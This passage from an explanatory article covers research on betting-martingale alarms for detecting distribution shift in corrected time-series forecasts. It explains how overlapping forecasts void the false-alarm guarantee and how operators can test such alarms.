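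Correction can also keep the alarm from detecting a real change. Han and colleagues applied a large, permanent shift to the series. In all but the weather series, the filter's scores jumped to between 7 and 42 times their earlier average for the first 96 steps, then fell to between 11% and 33% of that average over the next 96, because the filter had adjusted to the change and overshot. In an hourly series, 96 steps is four days, so an alarm that missed the first four days after the shift would have measured unusually small errors.

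The original model's errors stayed high for as long as the researchers followed them. In a test with a smaller permanent shift, they used a restarting version of the bet with a limit of 400 and gave it only one score in every 96 to reduce the overlap. Within 960 steps, it detected the shift in 28 of 45 runs when it used the original model's errors and in none when it used the filter's. It raised no alarms over the same period in the 45 unshifted runs. An operator can therefore keep the uncorrected forecasts for monitoring while users receive the corrected ones. The alarm still has no proven false-alarm rate, because the scores it uses are not independent even after this thinning.

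Under the two realistic schedules for receiving answers, the filter was less accurate than the original model's uncorrected forecasts in 29 of 30 combinations of model, series and schedule. Another correction method, ORCA, improved on the original model in all 12 combinations outside the weather series, so the problem lay with this filter rather than with correction in general. An operator who checked only the alarm would not have learned that the whole correction system was making most forecasts worse.

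### Testing the alarm as deployed

Han and Qu advise operators to test the alarm on data without shift, using the exact setup they will deploy and running it for as long as it will run in use, and to report how many alarms it raises. They also recommend checking the scores for serial dependence and separately testing the parts that have no guarantee, so that operators don't credit the guarantee with benefits that come from elsewhere.

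Test data without shift must pass through the full system and reproduce the overlap and serial dependence of the real series. The alarm passed when the researchers fed it random scores but failed when the filter produced the scores. Holding the filter's noise estimate fixed then seemed to repair the alarm on artificial data, where 1 to 3 of 60 runs had alarms, but all 45 runs on the real series still had them. The test also needs many runs, because even with no alarm in 60 independent runs, an operator could only just rule out a false-alarm rate above 5%, by the same calculation as for zero cases in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

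Using only scores 96 steps apart, which share no answers, partly fixes the problem. With this change, the live alarm fired in 10 or 11 of the 45 real runs instead of all 45, but much of that reduction came from checking less often. After a permanent shift, the median wait for an alarm was between 640 and 8,437 steps, or roughly four weeks to a year for an hourly series.

### The theorem and its premise

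These alarms don't contradict Ville's inequality. The martingale tests exchangeability, and the scores were not exchangeable, so the alarms were correct. That is a good reason to keep using them where cases are close to independent, as with unrelated loan applicants. A betting test can also check a different hypothesis, such as a limit on the error rate, for which the cases need not be exchangeable.

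The reply is less helpful to an operator who chose this alarm for its 5% cap. Han and colleagues prove that overlap between forecasts is enough to make even a perfect forecaster's scores non-exchangeable, so an operator with overlapping forecasts can know before collecting any data that the premise fails. A limit of 20 then carries no guarantee, and the operator has to find its false-alarm rate by experiment. The evidence on how badly the alarm can perform comes from one group's work on one main filter design and five series, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

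The premise also doesn't explain all the harm. On artificial data with real sudden changes, where an alarm was appropriate, Han and Qu found that the filter took an average of 128 to 155 steps to recover with the alarm and 95 to 128 without it. Its final error was also about four times as high with the alarm. A more accurate alarm would have triggered the same bad response less often but would not have improved it. Han and Qu note that none of the alternative tests they discuss comes with a response that limits the harm from a false alarm. The October study tried one such limit by removing the quadrupling and preventing new alarms from restarting a response already under way. Only 1 of 450 runs then hit the safety limit, although the filter still did badly when the answers it learned from were wrong for a long stretch.
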